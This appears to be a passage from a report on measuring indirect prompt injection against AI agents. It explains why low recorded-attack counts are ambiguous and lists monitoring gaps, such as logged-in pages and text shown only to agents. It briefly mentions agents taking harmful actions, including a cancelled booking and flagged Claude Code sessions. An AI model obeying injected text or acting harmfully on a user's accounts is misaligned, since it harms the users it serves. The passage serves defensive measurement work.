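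### Why a low count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded attacks depends on how many attackers try, how often they succeed, and how many successes someone notices and reports. These invented figures show how very different situations can produce the same record:

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
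| Effective defences | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Poor detection | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

OWASP's explanation corresponds to the second row. To check it, researchers would need the number of hostile items that reached agents, the total number of items those agents read, and a human-reviewed sample of alarms. They would also need records of what each agent did after reading a hostile item, to distinguish attacks blocked because the model ignored the injection from those that led to a tool call and may have succeeded.

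To separate the second row from the third, an organisation needs to measure what its monitoring misses. It can have authorised testers carry out known attacks and count how many its staff detect. It can also search old logs after a new type of attack becomes public. Consistent labels would make the results easier to combine. According to Hinton, MITRE added indirect prompt injection to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques, in October 2026, which should help investigators record the cause of an incident as well as the damage.

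The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues support the first row fairly well for the public web, since they found that serious attempts were rare and mostly crude. The same conclusion would be unsafe for enterprise email, because researchers have demonstrated leaks that a company's own monitoring might not record, and nobody has published a comparable count of hostile messages.

### Settings and assets with little monitoring

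Both large scans used Common Crawl, so they share its gaps. Common Crawl omits most social media and pages behind a login, where a browser agent can do the most damage. A site could also show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to the archive. Searches for known phrases miss new wording and many injections in other languages.

| Setting | What the published data cover | What they hardly cover |
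|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Very little | Private email, calendar invitations and connected accounts |
| Browser | Public web pages | Logged-in pages, social media and text shown only to agents |
| Developer | Hidden text on GitHub; credentials in published packages | Commands that agents run on developers' machines |
| Enterprise | Managers' survey answers | Support tickets, internal documents and shared memory |
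| Cloud | Scripts on Cloudflare; probes of exposed deployments | Messages between agents and misuse of valid tokens |

The gaps are just as large when the evidence is sorted by asset. A count of hostile pages doesn't show whether any session or account was at risk, and the evidence on payments and business records comes almost entirely from surveys. Scans for hostile text also miss harm that involves no attacker, such as the cancelled gym booking. Anthropic's figures on harmful actions in Claude Code sessions are a rare exception, but they cover only one company's coding agent and only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.
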